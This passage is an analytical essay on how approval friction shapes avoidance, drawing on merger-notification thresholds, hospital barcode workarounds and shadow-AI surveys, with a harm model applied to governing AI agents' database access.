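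Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the rule affected mergers but objects that the study does not show the extra mergers harmed anyone. The study's industry categories are much broader than real markets, so two firms counted as competitors may never have sold to the same customers. The government also blocked only 13 mergers per year before the change and nine per year after it, too few to show whether the exemption let through deals the government would have blocked.

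*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis clinics, answers part of this objection because it measures harm to patients in local markets. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only about half of these changes were reportable. Wollmann finds that when a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the government made the buyer give up the clinic in almost 90 per cent of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent. Dialysis is unusual because Medicare sets most prices and clinics compete on quality, so the harm may take another form in other industries.

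Small steps also added up in the dialysis market. A single clinic might be worth only $3 million to $5 million, so a chain could come to dominate many towns through purchases that were each far below the limit.

Companies also disclosed less once they no longer had to notify the government. Law firms warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can draw the authorities' attention to it. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann finds that the number of mergers with an undisclosed price rose by nearly 50 per cent after 2001 relative to those with a disclosed price. An exemption can therefore deprive officials of some of the public evidence they would need to judge whether the exemption was wise.

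Some acquisitions escape competition review because the reporting rule measures the wrong thing. For many mid-sized deals, the duty to report depends on the assets in the target company's accounts, which leave out most of the patents and brands the company developed itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, estimate that counting these would add about 263 reported deals a year. A company makes the same mistake if it reviews an AI system's requests for access only when they cover more than ten database tables, since a single table of bank details may matter more than 40 others.

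Kepler and colleagues also found signs that companies act early. A new accounting standard was going to add leases to companies' balance sheets, which would make more deals reportable. After the standard was announced but before it took effect, the share of unreported deals rose by 50 per cent.

### Nurses and barcode checks

In many hospitals, a nurse must scan a medicine's barcode and then the patient's wristband before giving the medicine. The computer warns the nurse if the two do not match. Like an approval prompt, this check takes only moments but interrupts the work many times a day.

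In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues identified 15 kinds of workaround at five American hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff and analysing computer logs. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes or their own belts to scan them without going to the bedside. Others scanned one package twice instead of two packages. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the barcode check for 4.2 per cent of patient identifications and 10.3 per cent of medicines.

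Many of the 31 causes lay in the design of the equipment or the hospital's procedures. Of the patient overrides with a usable explanation, 60 per cent involved a missing or unreadable wristband, and another 22 per cent involved equipment failures such as flat batteries. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms. Some barcodes were unreadable because labels reminding staff to scan them covered them up. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds. They conclude that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it".

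Logged explanations have limits, though. More than three-quarters of the medicine overrides recorded only that the barcode would not scan, not why. A nurse in a hurry has little incentive to explain. The log also doesn't show when a nurse scans a copy of a barcode on the doorframe, because the computer records a normal scan.

For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues sent observers to accompany nurses in four Dutch hospitals. They saw at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 cases in which a nurse gave a medicine. The Dutch and American figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted different things. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when a ward had at least six patients per nurse as when it had five or fewer. Nurses' experience made no significant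 difference, which suggests that workload matters more than ignorance of the rules, although busy wards may also differ in other ways.

Although staff often worked around the barcode check, it still seems to have stopped many errors. Over one year, staff at the four American hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 warnings about the wrong medicine or patient, instead of overriding them. That is nearly four warnings for every 1,000 scans. Nurses might have noticed some of these mistakes anyway, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

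### Employees who use unapproved AI tools

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. The largest survey to cover it is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the summary of its results in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44 per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing when they used it. At work, 70 per cent used free public tools, while 42 per cent used tools their employer provided.

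Surveys from 2026 put the share of workers who use AI without approval or oversight between about a third and three-quarters, partly because their questions differ. IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of 2,000 British and American employees used unapproved tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026), published in October, reports that half of workers did so every month. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* cites a survey by the computer maker Lenovo in which up to a third used AI without IT oversight.

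The highest of these figures is the least informative about avoidance. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76 per cent of 1,020 employees used AI tools they had found on their own. But 52 per cent had an employer that supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, which left many without an approved tool to avoid. Some employees also do not know the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that 34 per cent of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21 per cent had ever received a warning about AI policy.

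In a survey cited by Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 93 per cent of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools, compared with 59 per cent of all employees surveyed. An engineer who sees a director skip the approval process is less likely to believe it matters.

Internet traffic records are better evidence of whether an approved alternative helps, because they do not depend on what employees admit. The security company Netskope found that the share of AI users with personal AI apps fell from 78 to 47 per cent in a year, while more people used accounts managed by their employer. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* gives Netskope's figures for Europe, where the share of users with personal accounts fell from 79 to 43 per cent and the share with managed accounts rose from 28 to 72 per cent.

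One would expect this if employees prefer an approved tool once they have a good one. But there was no comparison group, and companies may have blocked personal accounts or trained their staff in the same year. The two European shares now add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of users have both kinds of account. An approved tool apparently reduces unapproved use, but some employees continue to use unapproved tools.

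Company traffic records also miss what people do on their own devices. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, three of whom used AI on a personal laptop but not on their work computers. They were unwilling to give up a tool that helped them work as fast as their colleagues. If a company bans AI and its staff switch to their own laptops, the ban will look successful in its traffic records. The growth in managed accounts makes a switch to personal devices an unlikely explanation for most of the European fall, but an anonymous survey would help rule it out.

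### How much displacement cancels the benefit?

Suppose a company receives 100 risky requests, each of which would do one unit of harm if it granted them at once. After it introduces a delay, staff drop 40 of the requests and get 30 approved later. They pursue the other 30 by an uncovered path that is twice as harmful. The total harm is

(40 × 0) + (30 × 1) + (30 × 2) = 90

The delay has reduced harm by 10 per cent, even though staff gave up 40 per cent of the requests. More generally, if *a* is the share dropped, *m* is the share displaced and the uncovered path is *k* times as harmful, harm as a share of its original level is

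*H* = 1 − *a* + (*k* − 1)*m*

The delay reduces harm only if (*k* − 1)*m* is smaller than *a*, where *a* is the number of requests staff drop, *m* is the number they move to the other path, and *k* is how many times as harmful a request is on that path. When the other path is twice as harmful, staff must drop more requests than they move.

| Dropped | Only delayed | Displaced | Harm if the other path is twice as harmful | Harm if it is three times as harmful |
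|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 110 | 150 |

If the extra displaced requests come from staff who would otherwise have waited, the benefit disappears when 40 are displaced. If they come from staff who would otherwise have given up, the benefit disappears at 35, because each such request adds two units of harm instead of one. These figures assume that nobody uses the delay to make a request safer.

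The evidence does not support the claim that people only route around friction. That claim would make *a* zero, so *H* could never fall below 1 and every displaced request would make matters worse. But the merger rule had been preventing hundreds of deals a year, which went ahead once it was relaxed, and barcode warnings led nurses to correct thousands of apparent mistakes. When British car dealers had to wait before selling add-on insurance, separate sellers picked up at most 13 per cent of the lost sales.

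For AI, *k* is the more uncertain number. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an IBM finding that data breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average. But those organisations may have weaker security overall, and the figure does not compare the same task on an approved and an unapproved tool. Without a decent estimate of *k*, a company cannot tell whether 30 displaced requests are tolerable.

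### Closing the gaps, and what it costs

A company can define its rule by the result, so that it covers any means by which an agent can change a customer's record. A rule about requests for database access would miss a borrowed password. Broad coverage need not be expensive for the reviewer. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits worth about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million, mainly because most harmful deals would never have been proposed. His estimate leaves out the cost to the firms, and a company that reviews its own teams has to bear both costs. It also cannot inspect employees' own laptops without intruding on their privacy, so it may do better to keep customer data off those laptops.

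Reviewers can deal with splitting by counting small steps together. Suppose an agent needs a full review once it has gained access to more than ten tables within 90 days. A team that adds one table a week triggers the review in the eleventh week. A team that adds one every ten days never triggers it, although its agent gains about 36 tables a year, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Counting steps together also burdens careful teams. If a series of small steps leads to the same full review as one large request, teams have less reason to expand access gradually and may request it all at once.

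Avoidance is also easier to detect when such limits are not set at or just above a round number. Wollmann found 293 deals valued at exactly $50 million, but no more than ten in any of the nearby $100,000 bands he checked. Dealmakers like round numbers, so he could not use clustering around the limit to measure avoidance. Similarly, if a company sets its limit at 11 tables and many teams ask for exactly ten, they may prefer a round number. Many requests for 13 tables under a limit of 14 are more likely to be avoidance.

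A rule that applies to existing permissions as well as new ones removes most of the reward for acting early. It also disrupts teams that got their permissions in good faith, so the company might give them a few months to pass the review while their agents keep working.

Staff should be able to use an emergency procedure, but the company should log each use, end the access automatically and review the case the next day. This takes time, and the log is only as useful as the explanations staff give. If the form offers "urgent" as a reason, most people will choose it, so staff should have to state which system had failed and when. Fortune reports that 78 per cent of executives want to discipline staff for using unapproved AI, but employees who expect discipline have more reason to hide what they do, so their log entries may be less honest. Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching staff instead.

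Finally, the company can make the approved path faster for low-risk requests, so that fewer people have a reason to avoid it. The merger exemption was such a fast path, but size was a poor measure of harm, and the government usually heard nothing about the exempt deals. Wollmann suggests a simpler notice for small deals. Similarly, a company could let an agent read a table of public shop addresses immediately, as long as the team records the access.

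A faster path may also revive requests that the delay would have stopped. Suppose it brings 15 of the 30 displaced requests in the example above back to the approved path. Harm then falls from 90 to 75. But if it also revives 15 of the 40 requests that staff had dropped, harm returns to 90. The company therefore has to reserve the fast path for requests that really are low-risk, and check a sample of them, because teams will soon learn to word requests so that they qualify.
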